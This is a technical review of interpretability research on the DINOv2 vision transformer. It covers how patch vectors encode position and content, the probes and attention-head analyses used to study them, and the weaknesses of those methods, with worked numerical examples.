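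Chiaburu and colleagues' captions omit a square's position in the photograph entirely, because they describe each square as a separate close-up. A feature active on exactly the top row would probably score badly, unless the language model inferred the pattern from the numbering of the squares. Border features would also score worse, because each square covers 16 of DINOv2's patches, and averaging over them blurs a narrow band along an outline. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions discard visual information and that a low score may not reflect a flaw in the SAE.

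Annotations have a similar limit. The list of bird attributes has no entry for converging lines or the corner of a box, so features for these would count as unmatched. Even the monosemanticity score depends on another model's measure of similarity, and Chiaburu and colleagues used the standard ViT's to score DINOv2's features.

The scores are less biased against DINOv2 than this might suggest. With the matching-pursuit SAE, DINOv2's features scored 0.35 to 0.43, while those of SigLIP, which learned from captions, scored 0.28 to 0.32. Many of DINOv2's most active features are evidently easy enough to describe. But the comparison covers only the 200 highest-ranked features in each dictionary, on photographs that mostly show a single object, so it provides little evidence about rarer features or the layout of a scene.

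Defenders of these methods can also cite tests that depend less on language. The participants who predicted where the water feature would be active used only images. In blind comparisons, people rated SAE features clearer than neurons. Edited photographs provide a stronger test, because a feature must change when the concept changes and everything else stays almost the same.

People can test a feature without captions, but they are still likely to favour properties they have words for. Klotz and colleagues used edits to test causes, but only for concepts on an existing list. Stevens and colleagues changed DINOv2's features directly, but measured the effect with a probe for named categories such as sand and water.

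Interventions best avoid the problem when neither the change nor the measurement depends on a vocabulary, so that a feature can pass the test even if no one has a good name for it. To test a supposed position feature, an experimenter could shift a photograph by exactly one patch and check whether the feature's activity stays in the same part of the grid or moves with the objects. To test a supposed depth feature, they could change its strength and check whether a probe trained on distances from a sensor gives a different estimate.

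## Position and content in a patch's vector

DINOv2 adds a learned position embedding to each patch before the first layer, so a patch's vector contains information about where the patch is as well as what it shows. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by averaging over many images. Let $f_\ell^{(p)}(x)$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ for location $p$ in image $x$. The paper writes it as a sum of three parts:

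$$f_\ell^{(p)}(x) = \mu_1 + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{con}}^{(p)}(x)$$

$$\mu_1 = \mathbb{E}_{x,p}\big[f_\ell^{(p)}(x)\big], \qquad \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_\ell^{(p)}(x)\big] - \mu_1, \qquad \mu_{\text{con}}^{(p)}(x) = f_\ell^{(p)}(x) - \mu_1 - \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)}$$

The layer average $\mu_1$ is the mean over all images and locations. The position part is the mean vector at one location minus the layer average, so it is the same for every image. The content part is what remains.

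Suppose there are two images, a beach and a street, with two locations each, and every vector has two numbers:

| Patch | Vector | Layer average | Position part | Content part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, top | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Beach, bottom | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Street, top | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Street, bottom | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

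The four vectors average (3, 2). The two top patches average (4, 1), so the position part for the top location is the difference, (1, −1). Subtracting the layer average and this position part from the beach's top patch leaves its content part, (1, 1). The content parts at each location add up to zero by construction, so position and content are orthogonal on average whatever the model has learned.

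The names "position" and "content" are only approximate. Photographs often have sky at the top, so the average top patch contains some sky, which is included in the position part. Any effect of location that varies between images is included in the content part. The position part also depends on the dataset, here 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

### Location through the layers

Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer of DINOv2-B to identify a token's location, using a million ImageNet images. Accuracy was almost perfect in the early layers and stayed high until about layer 8, then fell sharply. The classifier has one weight vector for each location, and these vectors span fewer dimensions in deeper layers, with about two by the last layer. Averaging the tokens at each location, which is nearly the same as computing the position part above, gave similar results.

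With many dimensions available, every location can have a direction of its own. With two, the code resembles a pair of coordinates:

$$\text{location code} \approx r\,u + c\,v$$

where $r$ is the row, $c$ is the column, and $u$ and $v$ are two fixed directions. The patch at row 4, column 7 then has almost the same code as its neighbour at row 4, column 8. A little variation in content along $u$ or $v$ is enough to confuse the two, although a probe can still tell the left of the image from the right.

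*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* also compares DINOv2-B with a ViT of the same size trained on labels. Exact locations were easier to decode from DINOv2 in layers 5 to 8, but both models ended at about 20% accuracy (chance is 0.4% for DINOv2 and 0.5% for the supervised ViT, which has fewer patches). The researchers also plotted the position parts along their first three principal components. In DINOv2, the points formed a nearly flat sheet at every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised ViT, the sheet had collapsed towards a line by layer 5.

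One paper reports that DINOv2's location code shrinks, and the other that DINOv2 preserves it. These findings can both be true, because a code that shrinks from many dimensions to two can still represent a grid. The plots show only three dimensions, so they can't reveal the others that the early layers use. The supervised ViT loses more because its code shrinks to a line, which can't keep rows and columns separate. If the line encoded only the row, for example, all 14 patches in a row of that model's 14 by 14 grid would have the same code.

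### Predicting coordinates instead of exact patches

Exact accuracy can make a rough location code look worse than it is. If a probe guesses at random among the right patch and its eight neighbors, it is exactly right only 11% of the time, ignoring the edges of the grid. Yet its $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates that it predicts, is about 0.97.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, measured $R^2$ for several models. They used microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising sky. They repeated the test on photographs of textures:

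| Model | Training | $R^2$, microscope images | $R^2$, textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | Self-supervised | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2-B | Self-supervised | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| DINOv3-S+ | Self-supervised | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| MAE-B | Self-supervised | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| SAM | MAE, then human-guided segmentation | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| CLIP-B | Captions | 0.12 | 0.03 |

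A negative $R^2$ means the probe did worse than always guessing the average coordinates. For DINOv2, $R^2$ stayed fairly steady across layers even though exact locations became harder to decode, as the coordinate account predicts.

The supervised ViT's score near zero is harder to reconcile with its 20% accuracy in the other study. The difference probably comes from the amount of training data. Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each image, using about 2.5% of its patches. Their images were at most 1,024 pixels across, so each probe had to learn weights for 768 numbers from no more than about 130 examples. With so few examples, a probe can find location only if it is strongly encoded. The other study trained on about a million tokens, which lets a probe detect weakly encoded location too. The supervised ViT may therefore still encode location, but much more weakly than DINOv2.

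It isn't clear which part of training preserves location. SAM, a segmentation model from Meta, scores highly despite its supervised training. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that it either kept location information from its self-supervised pretraining or needed that information to label individual pixels. Needing patch-level outputs can't fully explain the high scores, though, because the original DINO also scores highly and its loss uses only the CLS token.

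DINOv3's high score is also surprising because the model adds no position embedding at the start. Instead, each layer rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on location, so attention scores depend on the relative positions of patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues nevertheless found that individual neurons in DINOv3 became more closely tied to location with depth, whereas those in DINOv2 became less closely tied to it. In a small experiment, a single attention layer with this rotation learned to output absolute coordinates from a fixed random input.

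### How content changes with depth

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* also uses the split to compare content between layers. For each image, it joins all the token vectors of a layer into one long vector and correlates it with the corresponding vector from another layer. DINOv2's full vectors remained fairly similar from early to late layers, but its content parts were much less similar. In the supervised ViT, both the full vectors and the content parts remained highly correlated between early and late layers.

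The researchers conclude that a persistent location code hides how much DINOv2's content changes. They suggest that DINOv2 gradually adds context to a patch, such as the face around an eye, while the supervised ViT mostly refines what the patch already represents. They also propose that the stable grid and changing content together explain why DINOv2 is better at recognising whole shapes, but they don't test this by changing either one.

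The comparison shows that the content vectors change, but not that they gain information, since a layer that only rotated every vector would also lower the correlation. The full vectors may have looked similar because of the layer average $\mu_1$ rather than position, since the content part lacks both. If a few neurons have large values in every layer, they could produce much of the similarity. Subtracting only $\mu_1$ and repeating the comparison would separate the two effects. The calculation also includes the CLS and register tokens, and the supervised ViT has no registers.

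### Features that are always active

The three always-active features in the SAE dictionary of Fel and colleagues also encode location, indicating whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the grid. These features aren't sparse, and Fel and colleagues describe the representation as a mixture of a few dense features and many selective ones.

A missing "top" feature may seem odd, but three features are enough to describe a two-dimensional sheet. SAE activations can't be negative, so two features can't cover a whole plane, while three can if they point in suitable directions. Suppose the directions, written as horizontal and vertical coordinates, are

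$$d_{\text{left}} = (-1,\ 0.5), \qquad d_{\text{right}} = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad d_{\text{bottom}} = (0,\ -1)$$

Adding equal amounts of left and right gives (0, 1), which is the top centre. Fel and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but it would be easy to check. If it is correct, the left and right features should both be active on patches near the top centre.

These three features probably don't contain all the information about location. In DINOv2-S, the activations of some neurons form a smooth ramp across the grid for every image that Pawlowsky and colleagues show. When they set the four most position-dependent neurons to zero, $R^2$ on microscope images fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, because the other neurons contained enough information to replace them. Removing three sparse features could have a similarly small effect.

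### Why the colour maps are smooth

Papers about DINOv2 often include colour maps made with PCA. To make one, a researcher finds the first three principal components of a photograph's patch vectors and uses each patch's coordinates along them to set its red, green and blue values. The colours usually change smoothly within an object and more sharply at its outline.

A location code could produce smooth colours by itself, since neighbouring patches have similar coordinates. Fel and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first compared the location code with the principal components of individual images. Location corresponded mostly to the third to fifth components, so it wasn't the main source of variation. They then took the directions that their location classifier used, formed an orthonormal basis $B$ from them, and removed them from every patch vector:

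$$x' = x - BB^{\top}x$$

A new colour map of the remaining vectors was still smooth and still followed the outline of the animal. This is evidence that location isn't necessary for the smoothness. However, Fel and colleagues show the result for only one photograph, of a rabbit, and don't measure smoothness numerically. The result is unsurprising, since a patch showing fur usually lies next to others showing fur.

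A model from Pawlowsky and colleagues provides stronger support. They removed DINOv2-S's position embedding and instead lowered the attention scores between distant patches, measuring distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so that no location is special. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce the original features, except for the four most position-dependent neurons. On microscope images, $R^2$ for location fell from 0.86 to −0.06, but the colour maps remained locally smooth and segmentation scores on everyday photographs were about the same.

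Location can still dominate a colour map when the content varies little. On microscope images, Pawlowsky and colleagues found colour gradients across DINOv2's maps that didn't correspond to anything in the material. Clustering the features sometimes divided a uniform material into vertical or circular zones. A map can also hide location, because the colours show only the first three components.

### Does the content part still contain location?

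*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports that a linear probe on the content part identifies a patch's location no better than chance at any layer. The researchers present this as evidence that the split works and conclude that the content part contains negligible information about position. However, subtracting the location averages almost guarantees that a linear probe will fail.

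The probe gives each location $k$ a score, $w_k \cdot \mu_{\text{con}} + b_k$, and training minimises the cross-entropy. Consider a probe with all its weights and constants set to zero, which gives each of the 256 locations the same probability. The gradient of its loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{256}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\mu_{\text{con}}] - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{\text{con}} \mid p = k]\Big) = 0$$

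Both averages are zero because the split has already subtracted the mean at every location. The loss of a linear probe is convex, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Training therefore can't find anything better than uniform guessing, at least on the images used to compute the means. The paper describes training the probe on 5,000 images and scoring it on all their tokens, with no separate test set. The result confirms that the researchers subtracted the means correctly, but provides very little evidence about other traces of location.

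A linear probe can miss information about position, as the beach and street example shows. The content parts are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the top, and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) at the bottom. Both pairs average zero, so a trained linear probe gives each location a probability of one half. But multiplying the two numbers in each content part gives 1 for both top patches and −1 for both bottom patches, which identifies the location every time. In real photographs, the spread of the vectors could also indicate position. For example, the content parts may vary less at the top if top patches often show plain sky and central patches show many kinds of object.

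A better test would be to compute the averages on one set of images, train a nonlinear probe on a second set and test it on a third. If the probe succeeded, it might still be relying on content that tends to appear in certain places. To rule this out, the experimenter could repeat the procedure after shifting every photograph by a random amount and moving whatever leaves one edge to the opposite edge. Every object would then be equally likely to appear anywhere in the grid.

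If the nonlinear probe failed, it might be too weak. The experimenter could add a faint location signal to the content parts and check whether the probe detects it. Repeating this with weaker signals would show how much location information the probe could miss. A single failed probe can't establish that the content parts contain no location information, but these tests could set a useful limit on how much they contain for particular kinds of signal.

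In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) removed location from the features and measured the effect on matching points between photographs, such as the same ear on two different cats. They chose this task because location can cause false matches between patches that merely occupy the same place. They used the features of a noise image to estimate the directions that encode location, then removed those directions with the same kind of projection as Fel and colleagues. With a tolerance of 10% of the object's size, correct matches rose from 45.0% to 50.0% for DINOv3, but only from 50.5% to 50.8% for DINOv2.

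The improvement shows that the removed directions interfered with matching in DINOv3. But the method's standard setting removes 500 directions, far more than are needed to encode a pair of coordinates, so some of them may encode other things. Cuttano and colleagues acknowledge that better matching doesn't prove all the positional bias is gone.

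## What attention heads do

Attention heads are the only parts of DINOv2 that move information from one token to another, whether it concerns a patch's position or its content. But "what a head does" can mean four different things:

- The attention map is the set of weights $a_{ij}$, which measure how much token $i$ reads from each token $j$.
- The query-key match is the reason a weight is high. It consists of the properties of tokens $i$ and $j$ that make $q_i \cdot k_j$ large.
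- The copied content is what the head adds to token $i$.
- The removal effect is the change in the model's features, or in its performance on a task, when an experimenter deletes the head's output.

Evidence about one of these often reveals little about the others. Attention maps are the easiest to plot, and many descriptions of heads rely on them.

### Three heads with the same map

An attention map doesn't show why two patches match. For example, suppose each patch's vector has two numbers, one for how ear-like the patch is and one for its height in the frame. In a photo of an upright dog, both ears are (2, 2) and the nose is (0, 0). In a photo of a dog lying on its side, one ear is high (2, 2), the other is low (2, 0), and the nose is level with the high ear (0, 2).

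Three heads calculate their scores in different ways. The table lists the scores that the reading patch gives to one ear (the high one in the second photograph), the other ear and the nose:

| What the head multiplies | Upright dog, an ear reading | Dog on its side, the high ear reading | Dog on its side, the nose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear-likeness of both patches | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
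| Height of both patches | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 4 | 4, 0, 4 |
| Ear-likeness of the reading patch, height of the other | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

For the upright dog, all three heads give each ear a weight of about 0.495 and the nose a weight of 0.009 (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{64}$). Someone seeing this map would probably conclude that the head connects ears with ears, which is true of only one head. The other photograph and a different reading patch distinguish the three heads. A large collection of maps is much more informative than a single map, but only if it includes cases where the explanations predict different weights. Such cases may be rare, because ears are usually near the top of a dog.

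### DINO's maps and human gaze

In 2021, Caron and colleagues plotted the CLS token's attention maps in the last layer of the original DINO and found that they tended to cover the main object in the photograph. This increased interest in these heads because DINO is trained without labels for object boundaries. They turned each map into a rough outline by keeping the highest-weighted patches that together made up 60% of the attention. Late-layer maps from ViTs trained on labels worked poorly for this purpose.

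Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, made a similar comparison with the large version of DINOv2. They averaged the CLS token's maps over the last layer's 16 heads and counted a patch as part of an object if its weight was above the image's average. The overlap with the true outlines (mIoU) was:

| Model | ImageNet photographs (%) | PASCAL VOC photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
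| DeiT III, trained on labels | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| CLIP | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| DINOv2 without registers | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 53.7 | 55.5 |

DINOv2's attention maps follow objects better than the other models' maps do, partly because a few background patches absorb much of the attention in DeiT III and CLIP. But a model whose maps follow objects better doesn't necessarily have better features. Nozawa and colleagues also trained models of different sizes on ImageNet with DINOv2's losses. The base model's maps overlapped with objects more than the large model's did (68.3% versus 63.7%), yet a linear segmentation probe worked better on the large model's patch tokens.

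Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa also compared attention maps with human gaze in an eye-tracking study. According to the study's title, "human-like attention and distinct head clusters" emerge in self-supervised ViTs. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which is about giving ViTs human attention biases, cites this study.

A match with human gaze is evidence about where a head attends, but people and the head could select the same region for different reasons. Framing could also produce part of the match, because people tend to look near the centre of a picture and photographers tend to put the main object there. One control is to compare people's gaze on each image with the head's maps for other images. If gaze matches the head's map for the same image more closely, the extra agreement must depend on what that image shows.

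### How training changes the maps

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared the attention heads of six ViTs of the same size. One was trained on ImageNet labels and another, CLIP, on image captions. DINO and MoCo v3 learned by matching different views of an image, and MAE and BEiT by filling in hidden parts of images. For each head, the researchers averaged the CLS token's attention map over 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

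In the middle and later layers of DINO and MoCo, most average attention maps were blobs in the centre. Walmer and colleagues attribute these to heads that attend to the main object, which is usually in the middle. MAE and BEiT had more varied maps, probably because these models must reconstruct every part of the image. The label-trained ViT and CLIP had scattered patterns that repeated across heads and layers and had no obvious connection to the scene.

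A head that follows objects and one that always favours the centre can look the same in an average attention map. Walmer and colleagues therefore also measured how much individual maps overlapped with the outlines of objects, using the best head in each layer. In all six models, the overlap stopped improving between layers 3 and 6. It later fell in the label-trained ViT and CLIP, but the maps from MoCo, MAE and BEiT matched objects about as well as DINO's.

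Attention maps that follow objects are therefore not unique to DINO, and they appear well before the last layer. However, choosing the best head in each layer shows only that at least one head there follows objects. A layer with one good head and eleven poor ones would get the same score as a layer with twelve good heads.

Walmer and colleagues centred each patch token's attention map on the reading patch, then averaged the maps. Some heads read almost entirely from the patch itself, and others from the area around it or from a strip along its row or column. All six models also had "offset" heads, which read from a neighbouring area in a fixed direction, such as directly above.

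An offset head could help a model detect that an eye is above a nose. A head that attends equally in all directions can detect that the two are close but not which is higher. Walmer and colleagues suggest that offset heads are necessary in ViTs because, unlike a convolutional network, a ViT has no built-in way to detect how neighbouring features are arranged. Their presence in six models suggests they are useful, but showing they are necessary would require removing them.

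### When every patch has the same map

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, measured how much a map depends on which patch is reading. They used normalised mutual information:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here $q$ is a reading patch chosen at random, $k$ is a patch it reads from, chosen according to the attention weights, $I$ is their mutual information, and $H$ is entropy. Suppose an image has two patches. If each reads only from itself, NMI is 1. If each gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the other, NMI is 0.28. If both have the same attention map, NMI is 0, because knowing which patch is reading doesn't help predict where it reads from.

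Park and colleagues mainly compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches. In the later layers, NMI was much lower for MoCo. Its attention maps showed nearly the same object shape for every reading patch and head, which they call attention collapse. They say DINO behaves like MoCo, while BEiT and MAE behave like SimMIM. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar contrast mathematically for an assumed distribution of images.

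If every patch has the same attention map, a head adds the same vector to every patch. Park and colleagues found roughly this in MoCo, where attention moved the patches of one image in the same direction and moved different images apart. This makes images easier to classify but does little to distinguish the patches within them. In SimMIM, attention moved patches differently and increased the distances between them.

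The collapse in DINO's last layer occurs because the loss does not depend on the patches' final vectors, so the attention maps that their queries produce there do not affect it. Training adjusts that layer's query matrix only through the CLS token's query. The patches use the same matrix, so their maps are a by-product of training it for the CLS token.

This explanation doesn't apply to DINOv2 because its training includes a patch-level loss, which resembles SimMIM's training. Park and colleagues found that combining image-level and patch-level losses worked better than either alone, both with linear probes and after fine-tuning. But this doesn't show what DINOv2's attention maps look like, because its patch-level targets differ from SimMIM's and its training set is far larger.

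Nozawa and colleagues still found the CLS token's attention maps "overly similar" across heads in a large ViT they trained with DINOv2's losses. In one photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, every head in the last layer gave some weight to the box. But similar maps can result from different matches, as the three heads in the dog example show.

### Splitting the match into modes

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* examines the match directly. A head's score for two tokens depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks this product into 64 pairs of directions. Leaving aside scaling and constant terms, the score is

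$$q_i \cdot k_j = \hat{x}_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \hat{x}_j = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\,(\hat{x}_i \cdot u_m)(v_m \cdot \hat{x}_j)$$

Each term in the sum is called a mode. The direction $u_m$ specifies what the reading token must contain, $v_m$ specifies what the other token must contain, and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the connection. In the dog example, the head that matches ears with ears has one mode, with $u = v = (1, 0)$. The head that combines ear-likeness with height has $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$.

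The researchers then replaced each token with the sum of its layer average, position part and content part. This splits each mode into nine products, such as the content of the reading token times the position of the other. Ignoring which token is reading leaves six types, including content-content, content-position and position-position. For each type, the researchers calculated the energy, or squared size of the product, and averaged it over 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

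Some of this energy can't affect the attention map. If the key side of a product comes from the layer average, the product is the same for every token $j$, and adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves the softmax unchanged. If the query side comes from the layer average and the key side from content, the product shifts every token's attention toward the same content, which is the kind of collapse that Park and colleagues describe. The analysis merges these two cases into one type, although only the second can affect the attention map.

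#### What DINOv2's modes match

In both DINOv2-B and a ViT-B trained on labels, content-content and content-position products accounted for most of the energy, especially in the deeper layers. What patches show therefore seems to affect the scores more than where they are. The published examples for DINOv2 include:

- content-content modes that connect an eye with a head or an ear with a snout
- position-position modes that vary from left to right, from top to bottom or in waves across the grid
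- content-position modes that respond to certain object parts depending on where they are in the frame.

In every layer, content-position products had more energy in DINOv2 than in the label-trained ViT. This fits the evidence that DINOv2 preserves a two-dimensional location code while its content changes, since a head can combine content and position only if both are available.

DINOv2 also spread its energy over more modes than the label-trained ViT did, with a higher stable rank in every layer. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of a head's modes divided by the largest squared strength. A head with three modes of strengths 4, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 18/16, or about 1.1, because a single mode dominates. A head with strengths of 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. Describing only the strongest mode in each head would therefore miss more of DINOv2 than of the label-trained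 ViT.

When $u_m$ and $v_m$ point in the same direction, tokens read from similar tokens, and when they are perpendicular, a token with one property reads from tokens with another. In offset heads, $u_m$ and $v_m$ must differ in at least some modes, because if they were equal in every mode, the score from a patch to its upper neighbour would equal the score from that neighbour back to the patch.

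According to the paper's main text, the label-trained ViT's modes are nearly symmetric and DINOv2's are less so. But according to a figure caption, many of the label-trained ViT's modes point in opposite directions, which would make similar tokens attend less to one another. The evidence on symmetry is therefore less clear than the evidence on stable rank.

The two models also differ in patch size, registers and training data, so the comparison can't show that the lack of labels increased the content-position energy or the number of active modes.

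#### Do whole heads specialise?

DINOv2-B's 144 heads have 64 modes each, or 9,216 in total. The researchers plotted each mode in a triangle whose corners stand for content, position and the layer average. Most modes lay close to a corner, so the researchers conclude that most specialise in one kind of match. The clusters were slightly tighter for DINOv2 than for the ViT trained with labels.

The meaning of these plots depends on how the researchers scaled the energies. According to the appendix, they divided the energy of each interaction type by its total across a head's 64 modes. Suppose one mode has 5% of its head's position-position energy and 1% of its content-content energy. If the triangles use these percentages, the mode appears to favour position, even if the head has 100 times as much content-content energy as position-position energy. The plots would then show that modes differ,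 but not what each mode mainly contributes to the scores.

The paper is also unclear about how heads specialise. The main text divides them into content-content, content-position and position-position types, but the appendix says that specialisation appears more in individual modes than in whole heads, since one head can contain modes of different types. Labelling a head "a content head" could therefore hide a position mode that determines its map in some images. Modes are probably safer to label, but 9,216 modes are much harder to examine than 144 heads.

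### Probing single heads

The mode analysis covers only the query-key match, not the content each head copies. To test what each head's output contains, Shkolnikov (2026) tried to predict from it how far each finger was bent in photographs of hands. The photographs came from FreiHAND, a dataset that includes measured joint positions. The target for each finger was the average angle of three joints.

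Shkolnikov fitted linear probes to predict finger angles from the output of each of the 16 heads in layer 20 of DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers. He trained a separate probe for each head on 6,400 photographs and tested it on 1,600. Each probe had an $R^2$ between 0.40 and 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a probe on that layer's full patch vectors. Each head's output thus contained most of the information about finger angles that a linear probe could extract from the full patch vectors.

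Shkolnikov also looked for heads that specialised in particular joints by measuring the correlation between each joint's angle and the entropy of each head's attention map (how widely the head spreads its attention). The strongest correlation was only 0.28, and Shkolnikov concludes that geometry is distributed across all the heads.

This is a weak test of specialisation. A head could copy information mainly about the little finger while always spreading its attention equally widely. Comparing the heads' $R^2$ values for each finger separately would test specialisation more directly.

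The heads in layer 20 could also have similar overall scores because the tokens they received already contained much of the information about the angles. Patch vectors at layer 16 predicted the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.43. Each head compresses a token from 1,024 numbers to 64, which may be more than enough to preserve something about five angles. Replacing each head's value matrix with a random matrix of the same size would test this explanation. If the random matrices also scored about 0.45, we could infer little from the original scores about what the heads had learned to copy.

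### Specialised matches, shared information

The findings of the mode analysis and the finger experiment can both be true, because a head uses one pair of matrices to select what to read and another to copy it. The mode analysis seems to support a modular view, in which heads have separate roles, while the finger experiment seems to support a distributed view. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* presents the two views as competing hypotheses and argues for modularity.

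Suppose a hand fills half of every photograph and its fingers are bent by 30 degrees. Each hand patch has a value of 30, and each background patch has a value of 0. A content head attends only to the hand patches, so it outputs 30, while a position head attends equally to all patches and outputs their average, 15.

If the fingers bend by 40 degrees, the position head outputs 20 and the other head outputs 40. A linear probe can predict the angle perfectly from either head, because it only has to double the position head's output. The probe's $R^2$ is therefore the same for both heads, even though their maps are different and arise for different reasons.

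In real photographs the hand's size varies, so the position head would usually be less accurate. A head that specialises in a property isn't necessarily the only or best place to find it. Equal probe scores don't show that heads do the same thing.

The mode analysis covered all 12 layers of DINOv2-B on ImageNet photographs, while Shkolnikov probed one layer of DINOv2-L on photographs of hands. Applying both methods to the same heads would show whether heads with different matches contain similar information.

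### Training heads to specialise

Nozawa and colleagues tried to make the heads less alike by changing DINOv2's training. Their method chooses a random box in each training image and rewards heads that attend to different sides of its boundary. It works as follows:

1. Give the student the whole image. In its last attention layer, keep the five heads out of 16 that attend most to the inside of the box.
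2. Set the other heads' outputs to zero and multiply the remaining ones by 16/5 to compensate.
3. Give the teacher only the part of the image inside the box, and train the student to match its output.
4. Repeat the comparison with the five heads that attend most to the outside of the box, giving the teacher the image with the box masked.

Step 3 uses what the researchers call the inside-focus loss. With $x$ for the image and $b$ for the box, it is

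$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = -\sum p_t(x_{\text{crop}}) \log p_s(x,\ \text{heads for } b)$$

and the outside-focus loss in step 4 has the same form. The student can lower these losses if the heads that attend to a region also produce an output that describes it. Together, the two losses replaced 10% of the weight of DINOv2's usual image-level loss. For a large ViT with registers, trained from scratch on ImageNet, the results were:

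| | DINOv2's losses | With both focus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of a single head's map | 0.884 | 0.749 |
| Entropy of the maps averaged over heads | 0.927 | 0.917 |
| Segmentation from maps, ImageNet (mIoU, %) | 63.7 | 67.3 |
| Segmentation from maps, PASCAL VOC (mIoU, %) | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet accuracy, nearest neighbours (%) | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet accuracy, linear probe (%) | 82.6 | 81.8 |

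An entropy of 1 means a map gives equal weight to every patch. If the calculation covers the image's 196 patches, 0.884 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 106 of them, and 0.749 to about 52. Individual heads therefore attended to smaller areas. The average of all the heads' maps stayed almost as broad as before, so different heads attended to different areas.

Segmentation improved overall only with both losses combined. The inside-focus loss alone raised accuracy near the edges of photographs but lowered it in the centre. The outside-focus loss alone helped in a ring around the centre. Combining them kept most of these gains and lost much less accuracy in the centre.

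The method also worked on Meta's released large DINOv2 model. After further training with the focus losses, the overlap between its maps and the objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 53.7% to 61.6%. The same amount of further training with DINOv2's usual losses raised it only to 54.9%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The architecture evidently allows more varied maps than DINOv2's usual objective produces.

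The patch features behind the new maps don't seem much better. When Nozawa and colleagues used a linear probe for segmentation, the focus losses improved the base model's results on all three datasets but the large model's on only one, and the differences were small for both models. The method mainly makes the existing information easier to read from the attention maps. It lowers classification accuracy by about one percentage point and, for the large model, nearly doubles the training time.

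The heads specialise spatially, so one might usually attend to the left of the frame and another to the right. Nozawa and colleagues say the heads still specialise in content as well, but the entropy figures can't confirm this. Users also can't choose in advance which head will cover which area.

### Removing heads

Walmer and colleagues, Park and colleagues, Shkolnikov and the mode analysis all measured heads in intact networks. Their results describe correlations between a head and an object, a location or an angle, but don't show that the network needs the head.

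Nozawa and colleagues came closer to testing this with an image search task. A query photograph might show both a dog and a bicycle, and the model must find other images that contain whichever object the user has marked with a box. The usual method computes one vector for the whole photograph. The alternative keeps only the two heads in the last layer that attend most to the marked object, sets the other 14 to zero and rescales the output. The percentage of correct images among the top 100 was:

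| Training | Heads kept in the last layer | COCO (%) | PASCAL VOC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's losses | All 16 | 54.2 | 72.8 |
| DINOv2's losses | Two for each object | 55.2 | 74.2 |
| With both focus losses | All 16 | 52.7 | 72.4 |
| With both focus losses | Two for each object | 55.9 | 75.8 |

Removing 14 heads chosen by their attention maps improved the search in both models, and the gain was larger in the model with specialised heads. This is evidence that a head's attention map can partly predict what the head contributes to the output.

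A comparison that kept two random heads would make the evidence stronger. Some of the improvement could come from reducing the last layer's influence in general, which makes the output depend more on what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The test also used networks that Nozawa and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, so the released DINOv2 could respond differently.

Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiment on bird photographs, which did remove components from the released DINOv2, had no random comparison either.

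An experimenter could test Shkolnikov's claim that all heads contain similar information by deleting random groups of two, four, eight and then all 16 heads, using a probe fitted beforehand and kept fixed. A slow decline in the probe's accuracy would support the claim, while a sudden drop whenever a particular head was in the group would count against it. Removing one head at a time would probably be a poor test. If 16 heads contain the same angle, deleting one leaves 15 copies, so the probe's accuracy might hardly change even if the heads were essential as a group. The residual stream would need separate treatment, because it already contains the angle before layer 20.

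Testing the modes requires a finer intervention. To remove mode $m$, an experimenter can replace a head's query-key product with

$$W_Q^{\top}W_K - \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^{\top}$$

and then recompute its attention map. The value and output matrices stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the change in what the head reads. If content-position modes help DINOv2 to represent shape, removing them should damage shape recognition more than removing content-content modes of similar energy.

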